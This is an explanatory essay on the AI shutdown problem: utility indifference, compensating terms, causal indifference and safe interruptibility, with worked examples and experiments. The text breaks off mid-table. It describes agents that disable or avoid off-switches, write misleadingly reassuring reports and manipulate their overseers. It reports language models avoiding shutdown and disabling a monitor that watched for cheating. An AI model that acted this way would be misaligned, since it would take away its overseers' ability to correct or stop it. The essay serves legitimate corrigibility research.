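In the cases so far, influencing the button has lowered the agent's utility. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey compares two games that differ only in whether avoiding the button lowers or raises the robot's utility.

In both games the robot obeys a shutdown order if it receives one in a particular place, the button state, but it can take a route that avoids that place. Its compensation for shutting down is calculated at the button state. The robot has a faulty reward function one time in ten, and the button is there for those cases.

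In the first game, the robot would lose a trivial amount of utility by avoiding the button state, so it goes through that state, and the human can shut it down if it is faulty. The human gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9.

In the second game, the robot avoids the button state for a trivial gain. The human then loses 50 with half of the faulty robots, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5, and no strategy available to the human has a positive expected payoff.

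Holtman found the same tipping point with a full correction in place. At the third time step, the agent could press the button, disable it or leave it alone. Pressing or disabling it multiplied that step's car production by a set factor. When the factor was 0.98 or 0.99, the agent left the button alone. When it was 1.01, the agent always pressed or disabled the button. The correction cancels the value of the change of goals but not a separate gain from tampering.

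Holtman proposes making the button take a lot of resources to tamper with, which he thinks is typically not very difficult. In one design, a remote operations centre regularly sends the agent a message, signed with a secret key, that permits it to keep its normal goals. If the messages stop, the agent treats this as a button press. To disable such a button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key. Carey is less optimistic and argues that the agent could just as realistically find another use for the button's hardware and gain slightly from removing it.

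They may both be right, but about different kinds of tampering. Encryption makes it harder to forge messages, but no harder to reassure the people who run the centre. A test needs to find the easiest kind of influence, which may well be a sentence in a progress report.

### Why exact indifference leaves the choice open

At a factor of exactly 1.00, Holtman's simulator listed leaving the button alone, pressing it and disabling it as equally good courses of action. When the balance is exact and influencing the button carries no penalty, the agent has no reason either to disable the button or to avoid disabling it.

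Theorem 4 compares only actions that differ in v_N. When two actions have the same v_N, maximising expected utility does not determine which one the agent takes. Carey makes the same point about an agent that is continually kept exactly indifferent, whose behaviour is often undefined. Its choice then depends on an incidental detail, such as the order in which the program lists its options.

If the agent had to ask a human to break ties, there would be little point in having an autonomous agent, because, as Carey points out, compensation creates ties all the time. Wherever the agent could shut down, shutting down is worth exactly as much to it as the best alternative. It would have to defer to the human at every such point, and whenever its actions could change the chance of a shutdown. The warehouse agent would have to ask before packing each box.

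A fixed rule for breaking ties avoids the constant questions. The agent in Holtman's proof chooses, among equally good actions, one that leaves its reward function intact. A similar rule could favour leaving the button alone, but someone would have to define what that means, because some actions that make a press less likely are harmless. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, which reassures the programmers and so makes a press less likely. The rule also applies only to exact ties, so an error of a thousandth in the compensating term can override it.

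Ties can also break formal guarantees. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that utility indifference produces an agent that follows shutdown instructions in a weak sense, provided several conditions hold. One is that every policy that is best for the normal reward, given no shutdown instruction, keeps the human vigilant. If even one of these equally good policies makes the human inattentive, the condition fails.

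Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also do so in a slightly different one. Suppose that every policy within some margin of the best one shuts down in fewer than *N* steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin shuts down in fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that resembles shutdown but that it can leave. If an arbitrarily small change to the environment creates such a state, the guarantee can fail.

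An exactly indifferent agent that can freely influence its button doesn't meet the starting condition, because one of its best policies is to prevent the press and never shut down. The result requires a margin in favour of shutting down, which exact indifference doesn't provide.

### When a weak motive is enough for harm

A small error would do no harm if the agent always lost more utility by exerting influence than |*e*| × *d*. A weak motive becomes dangerous when the loss is smaller than that, which can happen in several ways.

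The simplest is that the agent gives up nothing by influencing the button. Thornley's First Theorem concerns situations in which the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and the choice affects only the chance of a press. Given six conditions on its preferences, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will reliably try to cause one, however small the preference is. Such situations can arise in routine work. If the warehouse agent has to send a daily report anyway, a reassuring wording may take no longer to write than a frank one.

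High stakes have a similar effect. Suppose the compensating term is 1 percent too low, and the agent can remove a 10 percent chance of a press by telling a lie that makes it give up one box. On a job worth 100 boxes, the error is 1 box and the lie would gain the agent 0.1, so it is not worth telling. On a job worth 10,000 boxes, the error is 100 boxes and the same lie would gain 10, so it is worth telling. A tester therefore can't judge whether 1 percent accuracy is enough without knowing the size of the job and the least the agent must give up to influence the chance of a press.

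The tolerable error also depends on how patient the agent is. Thornley's Third Theorem implies that more patient agents will give up more now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later. In Thornley's example, an agent that gets nothing for shutting down gives up 50 facts it could discover now, because preventing the shutdown lets it discover 101 later. Compensation reduces the amount at stake to the error in the payment, but patience still determines how much a distant error counts. If an agent discounts by 10 percent per step, an error in a payment 20 steps away counts for about an eighth of its size, while an agent that does not discount counts it in full. Thornley notes that patience also makes agents useful, so designers cannot just remove it.

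Soares and colleagues would not accept even a weak motive to manipulate the programmers. They argue that an agent with such a motive will search for ways to act on it, and that running this search is dangerous even if everyone expects it to fail. Whether the agent searches depends partly on how much utility it would lose by searching. An agent that could gain at most 0.001 from manipulation has no reason to look for a way if looking would lower its utility by 0.01. In the three-step model, however, the agent already compares all its first actions, so it would come across the manipulative ones without a separate search.

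Thorstad's point that an agent may value human preferences also affects the tolerance band. In Thornley's situations, nobody has asked the agent to stop. If people could ask first, an agent with such values would count evading the request as a loss in itself. That loss would discourage influence without the designers having to build in a penalty, but they cannot rely on it when they may have got the agent's goals wrong.

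An experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, described by Thorstad, suggests that small influences can tip the balance either way. Thirteen language models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would shut them down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Thorstad stresses that this was one task with no serious harm at stake. Still, o3 and GPT-5 had a tendency to avoid shutdown that one instruction could almost eliminate, and without that instruction it was enough to prevent shutdown nearly every time.

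## Testing a learned utility

So far the error in the compensating term has been a given number. In an agent that learns from data, the error comes from a model trained to predict U_N, U_S or the compensating term, and every prediction is somewhat wrong.

A wrong U_N does not upset the balance by itself. Suppose the warehouse agent has learned to count crushed boxes as packed. It will crush boxes, but it counts them the same way on both sides of the balancing equation, so it stays indifferent to the button and the programmers can stop it. A wrong U_S is harder to spot. The penalty half of *f* subtracts the value the agent expects from U_S, so an agent can pass every test of indifference and then respond to a press with behavior that only looked like shutting down in its training data. The balance fails when the compensating term is computed from different estimates than the agent uses to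 choose its actions.

### Where the errors come from

| Estimated quantity | Why the estimate goes wrong | What the error does |
|---|---|---|
| Value of carrying on | It is a long forecast | Makes the bonus in *f* too large or too small |
| Value after a press | Training contains few presses | Makes the penalty in *f* too large or too small |
| Chance of a press | It depends on how people react to the agent | Nothing while the balance is exact, but otherwise it changes the motive to interfere |
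| Either value, given a press or no press | One of the two cases is rare or never happens | Grows as the case becomes rarer, until the value is undefined |

Suppose the designers have records of 1,000 runs that began with the same first action, and the programmers pressed the button in 10 of them. The designers can estimate the value of continuing by averaging the output of the 990 runs without a press. If output in those runs has a standard deviation of 20 boxes, this estimate is typically off by about 0.6 boxes. They can estimate the value of what follows a press only from the other 10 runs, and if output varies as much there, that estimate is typically off by about 6 boxes.

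If nobody pressed the button in training, the data do not determine the value of a press. Thorstad discusses an argument by Krakovna and Kramar that starts from the same problem, that training leaves the learned reward undetermined in states the agent never visited.

Under exact balance, the chance that the shutdown button is pressed drops out of the agent's expected utility, so a wrong estimate of that chance is harmless. Once the balancing term contains an error, the agent's beliefs about its influence on the button matter more than its real influence. If the agent receives too little utility for shutdown and wrongly believes that a reassuring report would halve the chance of a press, it has a reason to write such a report.

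Each of the two expectations in *f* is undefined when its condition, a press or no press, has probability zero, and Holtman notes that no constant substituted for it would restore the balance. A learned model can hide this problem because a neural network returns a number even for a condition that never holds. A tester should record the condition's probability next to each estimate and treat the estimate as missing if hardly any training runs met the condition.

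Holtman's own term, *f*_c, has no such condition. However, it depends on the value of carrying on after a press, which an agent that obeys its button never does, so the model has to extrapolate from runs in which nobody pressed. Armstrong's random event on the button's wire would supply some direct evidence, because it occasionally blocks the signal. If it blocks one signal in 1,000, the designers need about 10,000 presses to see 10 cases.

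### Why the errors do not average out

Errors that average to zero can still do harm because the agent picks the action that looks best, and an action looks better when the error is in its favour. They would do little harm if the agent picked its actions at random. Holtman warns that an agent with an imperfect model of the world has an incentive to find and exploit the prediction noise in the model's weak parts.

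The size of the effect depends on how many options the agent compares. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the largest of 10 averages about 1.5 standard deviations, the largest of 100 about 2.5, the largest of 1,000 about 3.2, and the largest of a million about 4.9.

An error in the compensating term counts only if somebody presses the button, so it adds the error times the chance of a press to the action's expected utility. Suppose 1,000 actions are equally productive, half with a 10 percent chance of a press and half with a 50 percent chance, and the errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1 box. The largest error in each half is about 3 boxes, which adds 0.3 boxes in the first half and 1.5 in the second. The agent therefore chooses an action with a 50 percent chance of a press, and would give up as much as 1.2 boxes to do so. Negative errors do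 not offset this bias toward a press, because the agent avoids the actions they affect.

Real errors are rarely independent. Twenty wordings of one progress report will get much the same estimate, so they count as roughly one option, and 3.2 is too high for a thousand options of that kind. But a network can be far more wrong about unfamiliar situations than its errors on familiar ones suggest, and an agent that searches widely will come across unfamiliar situations.

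Holtman's remedy is to lower the predicted utility of an action when its outcome is uncertain. In an agent with a shutdown button, the reduction has to apply both when the agent chooses and in the compensating term. States after a press are the least familiar, so if the designers reduce their value only when the agent chooses, shutdown becomes worth less than carrying on and the agent has a reason to prevent it.

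### Comparing the error with the cost of influence

The rule for a constant error, that the agent will give up at most the error times the change in the chance of a press, extends to learned terms as follows:

1. Measure the error. For many first actions, compare what the agent expects after a press with what it expects without one. Separate the part of the gap that is common to all actions from the part that varies between them.
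2. Multiply the standard deviation of the varying part by the factor for the number of distinct options, such as 3.2 for 1,000.
3. Multiply the common part by the largest change the agent can make to the chance of a press. Multiply the result of step 2 by the highest chance of a press that it can reach.
4. Add the two and compare the sum with the normal utility that the agent must give up to exert this influence.

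Suppose the compensating term is 1 box too high on average, with a standard deviation of 2 boxes. The agent has 1,000 distinct ways of alarming the programmers, each of which raises the chance of a press from 10 to 60 percent and wastes 1 box. The common part of the error is worth 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 boxes and the varying part 2 × 3.2 × 0.6 = 3.8, for a total of 4.3. This exceeds the 1 box wasted, so the agent gains by alarming the programmers, even though the error is only a few percent of a 100-box job.

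To pass, the designers would have to cut the standard deviation to about 0.26 boxes. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, as it is for a simple average, they would need about 60 times as much data. The tester then repeats the check for actions that prevent a press, where the harm comes from a term that is too low on average.

### Whose estimate matters

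An agent that plans with a single model can be balanced even if the model is badly wrong about the world, because its estimate of the value of shutting down is added once and subtracted once. Holtman uses this to extend his proofs to learning agents. The learned model need not be accurate, but at any given moment it must be consistent enough that rewards do not depend on which reward function the agent carries.

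If the designers or a separate learned model supply the term, the difference between their estimates and the agent's own remains as an error.

The same thing can happen inside one agent. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on the rewards it receives. Suppose the agent receives the actual U_S after the button is pressed, plus a term calculated by a critic, a network that predicts future reward. The added value then comes from experience and the subtracted value comes from the critic, so they cancel only if the critic is right.

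Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* addresses this by giving one network two outputs, one that chooses actions and one that serves as the critic. Hudson argues that because both draw on the same information, it is reasonable to treat the critic's predictions as the beliefs behind the actions. This is plausible, but the outputs could still disagree, so a tester should compare them. Hudson also notes that training a critic for accuracy can teach it to steer the agent towards actions with predictable results. To prevent this, Hudson proposes training two critics against each other, so that the agent's choice of action benefits neither.

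Some mistakes can be harmful even with a shared model. For example, an agent might build the device that detects R_S inside the agent and then sabotages production. Holtman notes that an agent with a flawed understanding of physics might do this even if the device could never work, because the agent only needs to believe that it will.

Computer arithmetic adds small errors even when nothing is learned. In the first version of Holtman's simulator, rounding errors delayed the button press by one time step in a few of the simulated runs, and he improved how the second version handled them. His note concerns the timing of the press, not the compensating term. But an exactly balanced agent chooses between options with equal totals, so a rounding error in the last digit can determine its choice. A tester should therefore repeat close comparisons at higher precision before concluding that the agent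 has a preference.

### Agents that need no compensating term

Some learning agents need no compensating reward to be indifferent to interruptions, so there is no compensation term to estimate. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies reinforcement learning agents that a human operator sometimes overrides by pressing a button, which makes the agent temporarily follow a fixed policy, such as stopping all movement. The paper calls an agent safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

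One example shows how an agent can fail by avoiding interruptions. The agent can take an action that gives a reward of 1 per step but leads to a place where the operator interrupts it at least half the time, and an interrupted step gives nothing. Or it can stay where it is, where the operator never interrupts it, for 0.9 per step. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the first option is worth 2 and the second 1.8. With them, the first is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account stays where it is.

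The standard Q-learning algorithm avoids this mistake. It stores a value for each action in each state. After each step, it moves the value of the action the agent took towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An interruption in that next state does not lower the value of the best action there, because the agent did not take that action. The agent therefore still values the state as if it were free to act there.

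Sarsa, a related algorithm, updates its value estimates using the action the agent takes next. If that action is part of an interruption, its poor result lowers the estimated value of the states leading up to it, and the agent learns to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong's variant, Safe Sarsa, instead updates using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption makes the agent act differently.

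Their proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which it cannot do if the operator always overrides it in some states. The button therefore works only some of the time, with a probability that rises towards 1 as the agent learns. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also assume a finite number of states, each of which the agent can always reach again, so they do not cover permanent shutdown.

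Orseau and Armstrong prove a similar result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They leave open whether all algorithms can be made safely interruptible, including those that search directly for a good policy, and the case of interruptions the agent knows about in advance, where people would want it to prepare. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn at the same time and that operators can interrupt independently.

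The most important omission is agents that understand what a button does. According to the entry on utility indifference in Arbital, an online encyclopedia, Q-learning passes because it cannot represent being interrupted, and a general AI is unlikely to share this limitation. The entry adds that the result covers only agents that do not reflect on or modify themselves. An agent that plans with a model of the world can foresee a press and account for its effects, so it still needs a compensating term or some other fix.

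### What experiments have measured

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the theory in a small simulated warehouse. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. On the way it must cross a cell that interrupts it half the time, holding it there until the run ends. It can disable the interruption by making a detour to a button.

A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the actions it actually takes, learned to use the button, while Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions. Rainbow's result depended on a detail of the code. When the agent tries to go left and the interruption makes it move up into a wall instead, Rainbow has to record the result under "up". If it recorded the result under "left", it would learn that going left does not move it.

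The test is too coarse to detect a small imbalance. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same warehouse, gives a reward of 42 for the direct path without an interruption and 38 for the detour. An interrupted agent loses 1 per step up to the limit of 100, so the direct path has an expected reward of 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29. An agent without compensation gains 67 by taking the detour. If the compensation is slightly too low, the detour avoids a 50 percent chance of incurring the shortfall but lowers the reward by 4. The agent therefore uses the button only if the shortfall exceeds 8, and an agent with a shortfall of 7 would pass.

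*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes this test in a set of tasks for language models, where safe behaviour means not disabling or avoiding the off-switch.

The closest recent experiment on learned indifference comes from Hudson, who trained agents in a similar grid. At each step, the agent chose a move and whether to refuse a shutdown request. In the corrigible design, a critic estimated the value of each move if the agent refused. The agent received that estimate whether it refused or accepted, plus a bonus of 8 for accepting. Reaching the goal was worth 32. The request came with a 90 percent chance, and 89 percent of the 64 trained agents accepted it in one version of the grid and 92 percent in another. None of the four comparison designs exceeded 10 percent acceptance. In one of them, agents could not refuse requests, but 63 and 80 percent of them in the two versions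 pressed a button that stopped the requests from coming.

The comparison is less clear-cut than these figures suggest, because the agents in every design first trained on runs in which the agent refused shutdown. One design then gave a reward of 128 for accepting, four times the value of the goal. A reward-maximising agent would have kept returning to the cell until a request came, but only 9 percent of these agents accepted shutdown. Their behaviour reflected what they had tried in training more than the reward on offer.

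Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73 percent of the time. The rate fell to 1 percent when the prompt contained the corrigible version of the goal.

Other 2026 experiments also record choices. Biyani and colleagues measure how often models comply with shutdown requests, and use fresh recordings because fixed scenarios can leak into training data. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tries to shift a small model's forced choices between "keep" and "stop" towards "stop". It cautions that choosing "keep" does not show the model has a motive to preserve itself.

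None of these experiments measures the residual incentive, the amount of task reward that an agent would give up to change the chance of a button press. A model that disables its monitor 1 percent of the time may have no motive to do so, or a motive slightly too weak to outweigh the task reward it would give up.

The warehouse grid could measure the error in an agent's compensation if the experimenter replaced the detour with a penalty for using the button and lowered the penalty step by step. If an agent used the button at a penalty of 2 but not at 3, and the button removed a 50 percent chance of interruption, its compensation would be too low by between 4 and 6. A second button that caused interruptions would measure excess compensation in the same way. Each agent would need practice both with and without the button at every penalty, since an agent that has never tried the button may ignore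 it no matter how much it would gain.

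## Testing an agent that can influence the button

An agent with an exactly correct compensating term can still arrange for somebody to press its button. Theorem 4 shows that such an agent gives up no normal utility just to change the chance of a press. But it may gain by choosing when a press happens, for example only after bad luck.

### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. The agent observes whether the button is pressed and how the coin landed. U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails, and the agent cannot affect the toss. The agent can either watch or build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

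An exactly balanced agent ranks these two actions by E[U_N | no press]:

- watch: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- build the arm: 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

If the agent only watches, the coin and the button are independent, so heads and tails are equally likely if the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent builds the arm.

The extra 5 arises because *f* adjusts the agent's utility after tails to match the value of heads. Suppose shutting down is worth 20 under U_S. The arm makes *f* equal to 10 − 20 = −10. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets 10. If it lands tails, the arm presses the button, and the agent shuts down and gets 20 − 10 = 10. The two sides of the balancing equation are equal, but the coin still lands tails half the time.

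E[U_N | no press] is an average over the cases in which nobody presses the button, so an action can raise it by removing bad cases from that average. A school can raise its average exam mark in the same way by keeping its weakest pupils at home on the day. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis for acting to make good news more likely without making the good outcome itself more likely.

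The agent would build the arm even if doing so cut the value of heads from 10 to 6, because 6 is more than 5. The compensation error here is already zero, so better tuning cannot remove this motive.

The agent's motive to arrange a press after bad luck grows as good luck becomes rarer. Suppose the warehouse agent can pack 100 boxes in the ordinary way. If it instead stacked crates to the ceiling, it would pack 300 boxes one time in a hundred, and otherwise the stack would collapse and it would pack none. The gamble is worth 3 boxes on average, but if the agent also arranges for a press after every collapse, it values the gamble at 300. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever its luck is bad, so that the programmers press the button.

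The same reasoning gives the agent a motive to prevent presses that follow good news. If somebody else has built an arm that presses the button on heads, the button stays unpressed only on tails, and E[U_N | no press] is 0. Removing the arm raises it to 5. In practice the arm could be a group of programmers who would shut the agent down after an event with very high U_N, and the agent would have a motive to change the programmers. The button is meant for this case, because such an event is most likely to alarm programmers when U_N is wrong.

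A test of whether the agent will give up utility to change the overall chance of a press misses all of this. An arm that presses at random half the time leaves E[U_N | no press] at 5, so an exactly balanced agent gives up nothing for it. The tester should offer both this arm and the one that presses on tails, for which the agent will give up almost 5 units of utility.

### Treating the chance of a press as fixed

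One attempted fix is to put a constant in place of the real chance of a press. The Arbital entry on utility indifference considers an agent that maximises

0.75 × E[U_N | no press; *a*] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; *a*]

for each action *a*, however likely a press really is. Since the weights never change, the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely overall.

The agent can still choose which events go together with a press. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 percent chance of hitting Earth, U_N is 100 if it misses and 0 if it hits, and shutting down is worth the same whether or not it hits. If the agent leaves the button alone, the first part of the sum is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. If it takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits, then no press means a miss, and the first part is 0.75 × 100 = 75. The agent acts as if its commitment had cut the chance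 of a hit to 25 percent, but the asteroid is as likely to hit as before, and the agent will almost certainly press the button. Likewise, the agent would buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and act as if the ticket had a 75 percent chance of winning.

### Looking for a stable action

A constant such as 0.25 is also usually wrong. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, two AI safety researchers, considered a rule that uses the correct chance of a press instead. The agent looks for a stable action, meaning one that is still the best when the chance of a press is held at the value that action produces.

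In the version that conditions on the press, there may be no stable action. Take the asteroid again, and suppose this time that a hit is bad under U_S as well as U_N. The agent starts by assuming a 10 percent chance of a press:

1. Committing to press only if the asteroid hits seems to cut the chance of a hit to 10 percent. But a hit is almost certain, so under this commitment the chance of a press is really 99 percent.
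2. With the chance of a press held at 99 percent, it is better to commit to pressing only if the asteroid misses. That seems to cut the chance of a hit to 1 percent. Under this commitment, however, the chance of a press is really 1 percent.
3. With the chance of a press held at 1 percent, committing to press only if the asteroid hits looks best again.

The agent never settles.

### Setting the button from outside

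Olah and Taylor's full proposal also changes how the agent reasons about the button, using the do( ) operator from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. E[U_N | do(no press)] is the expected value of U_N if something outside the agent's world fixed the button in the unpressed position without changing anything that came before. In the coin example, fixing the button gives no evidence about the coin. Heads is as likely as tails with or without the arm, so both actions are worth 5 and the agent has no reason to build the arm.

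*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, the post in which Taylor formalised Olah's idea, applies the rule to a small game with four actions. Utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and depends on how promptly the agent shuts down if somebody does:

| Action | Does a press follow? | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed | Value at a 50% chance of a press |
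|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes, by the humans | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 | No | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

No single action is stable. If the agent shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and with the button held unpressed, the agent would have done better to make 10 paperclips. If it makes 10 paperclips, the humans press the button, and with the button held pressed, the agent would have done better to shut down. Taylor shows that a stable choice always exists if the agent may randomise. In this case, the stable choice is to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half.

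This agent neither presses the button nor destroys it, which is what Olah and Taylor wanted. But it values its plan at 5 and actually always gets 0, because when it shuts down, nobody has pressed the button and there are no paperclips, and when it makes the paperclips, the humans press the button and it has not shut down. One reader calculated that in a ten-step version of the game, the agent would value its best plan at about 5.6 and actually get about 1.1.

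The gap arises because the agent ignores the connection between the button and everything that leads up to a press. Another comment on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* illustrates this with a coin toss. Somebody tosses a coin where the agent can see it and presses the button if it lands heads. The agent makes either a paperclip, worth 3 if the button is pressed and nothing otherwise, or a staple, worth 2 if the button is not pressed and nothing otherwise. An agent that used the coin to predict the press would average 2.5. The agent that uses do( ) treats the press as independent of the coin, so it makes paperclips every time and averages 1.5. Similarly, a real agent of this kind could see its programmers walking towards the button and not prepare for a press.

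The Arbital entry raises the general worry that an agent reasoning like this might give the actual world a probability close to zero. Jessica Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) works out a possible consequence, using a physical device in place of do( ). On rare occasions a hidden mechanism holds the button up whatever anyone does, and equally rarely it pushes the button down. The agent maximises U_N in the first kind of case and U_S in the second, and gives no weight to the ordinary cases in which the button responds to a push. Nothing it does to the button matters in the cases it counts, so it has no reason to touch it.

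The agent can accept losing bets because it ignores the cases where the button goes down. Suppose the programmers push the button half the time, and somebody offers the agent a bet that pays 5 boxes if they push and the button stays up, and loses 1 box otherwise. The agent counts boxes only in cases where the button stays up, so it values the bet at 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 boxes. In reality a push almost always works, so the agent almost always loses a box.

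Taylor's other problem, which the post credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is more dangerous. If humans push the button and nothing happens, they may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombing it. That lowers U_N in exactly the cases where the agent counts it, so the agent has a reason to manipulate people in advance into not resisting when the button fails. People could be told never to use bombs, but Taylor calls that brittle and unrealistic. The problem also threatens Armstrong's 2015 design, in which a random event occasionally blocks the button's signal, because that agent also plans for the case where people press the button and nothing happens.

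Outsiders can deliberately exploit the bad bets. *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (So8res, 2014) announced the paper by Soares and colleagues, and readers proposed causal repairs in the comments. So8res, the forum name of Nate Soares, condensed these into one formula, which gives the agent U_N plus E[U_S | do(press)] if nobody presses the button, and U_S plus E[U_N | do(no press)] if somebody does. The formula seemed to satisfy every requirement in the paper, though Soares expected undesirable properties to turn up.

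Stuart Armstrong found one in the same thread. Suppose a press is certain, and someone offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 unit of U_N now and receives 2 if the button variable reads "no press". The agent gains 1 in the calculation with do(no press), so it accepts, and then it loses 1. If the payment instead depends on whether the humans physically push the button, the agent refuses, because do(no press) changes only the variable and leaves the humans pushing. So8res conceded the point. The obvious patch is to make the agent act as if nobody else could observe the variable, which So8res thought would be very hard to set up and an ugly hack.

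### Causal indifference

Carey and Everitt study a simpler causal rule in *Human Control*. A causally indifferent agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(no request)] + E[U_S | do(request)]

where a request is the human's instruction to shut down, and U_S is 0 if the agent and all its subagents shut down and −*k* if they do not. The weights on the two parts are fixed, so the agent need not search for a stable action.

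Normally, an agent's first action affects its utility partly by changing what the human asks for. Here the agent has no motive to influence the request, because both parts of the objective set the request from outside. If a lie would halve the chance of a request, the objective does not count that effect. A utility-indifferent agent also ignores its influence, but only by planning as if no request will come. A causally indifferent agent plans for the case in which a request does come as well, so it has a reason to stay able to shut down.

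Nor does the construction depend on an exact balance. Carey and Everitt's proof needs *k* to be larger than twice the best attainable normal utility, divided by the smallest chance of disobeying a request under any policy that ever disobeys one. If the best normal utility is 100 and that smallest chance is 1 percent, any *k* above 20,000 is enough. The tester therefore has a lower limit to check instead of an exact value. (A larger *k* does make the agent sacrifice more of U_N to stay ready for a request.)

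What the rule secures depends on several conditions, and three terms are needed to state them. A human is *vigilant* if they request shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent carry on would be worse for them than shutdown. An agent is *obedient* if it would shut down on request, and *cautious* if shutting it down leaves the human with an expected utility of at least 0. Carey and Everitt call an agent with all three properties shutdown instructable (it must be obedient and cautious, and must keep the human vigilant), and they prove that the human's expected utility from such an agent is never below 0. Their Propositions 16 and 17 say when the two kinds of indifference produce one:

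| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Every policy whose first action is best for U_N, given no request, keeps the human vigilant | Every optimal policy keeps the human vigilant, for all large enough *k* |
| Ability to obey | After each of those first actions, the agent can still obey | At least one obedient policy exists |
| Possible requests | Under every policy, a request and its absence both have some probability | No condition |
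| Caution | Every policy is cautious | Every optimal policy is cautious, for all large enough *k* |
| Result | The agent obeys the requests that actually occur | The agent would obey any request, even one that it never expects |

Causal indifference does better on nearly every row. The exception is the vigilance condition, which is about as demanding in both columns. Carey and Everitt prove that an indifferent agent is safe in their sense if it leaves its overseer vigilant and the other conditions hold, but they assume the vigilance rather than prove it. A tester therefore has to establish vigilance separately for each setting.

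### Manipulation for other reasons

In Carey and Everitt's Example 25, the vigilance condition fails. A human is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to carry on. The human asks for what they want unless the agent manipulates them, in which case a human who wants a shutdown asks for it only half the time. The agent's normal reward is 1 for staying on, plus a small amount γ for manipulating. Its shutdown reward favours shutting down.

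With γ = 0.01, the utility-indifferent agent compares its normal reward given no request, which is 1.01 if it manipulates and 1 if it does not. The causally indifferent agent adds the value of shutting down under do(request), but it can obey equally well whether or not it manipulates, so manipulation is again better by 0.01. Both agents therefore manipulate the human, but shut down promptly whenever the human asks.

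The human's side looks like this:

- With probability 1/2 they want the agent to carry on, and it does. This is worth 1.5 to them.
- With probability 1/4 they want a shutdown, ask for it and get it, which is worth 0.
- With probability 1/4 they want a shutdown, but the manipulation works and the agent carries on. This is worth −4.

The total is 0.75 + 0 − 1 = −1/4, against 0 for shutting the agent down at the start. An agent that did not manipulate and obeyed would have given the human 0.75. (The 1.5 is the value that yields Carey and Everitt's total of −1/4. The formula printed with the example gives −1 in that case, which cannot be right for someone who wants the agent to carry on, and would make the total −1.5.)

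Both agents manipulate the human to gain the 0.01, not to affect the request, and neither gives any weight to the missing request that results. In the warehouse, a progress report that leaves out the problems may take a minute less to write. An agent with a perfect balance will write that report to save the minute, and the programmers will not learn that they should press the button. Carey's earlier robot had the same kind of motive when it avoided its button for a trivial gain, and setting the button from outside does not remove that motive.

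Carey and Everitt propose instead to maximise reward subject to explicit constraints, so that the agent may consider only policies that are obedient and cautious and that keep the human vigilant. If such a policy exists, this works by definition. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, as they acknowledge, and designers who could write that function down would have much less need of a shutdown button.

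### Indifference and sensible bets

The bad bets that keep appearing are not an accident of any one design. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a forum post, proves that no agent can meet both of these conditions without having circular preferences:

- **Sensible bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
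- **Weak indifference.** If one action is better than another when the event happens, and also better when it does not, the agent prefers it, however the two actions affect the chance of the event.

The event could be a press of the shutdown button, but the proof uses a war between Northland and Southland, which exactly one of them will win. The agent sends a courier to one of the countries with a bet on either side. The courier argues for peace so persuasively that whichever country he visits has only a 10 percent chance of winning, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against that country.

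| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
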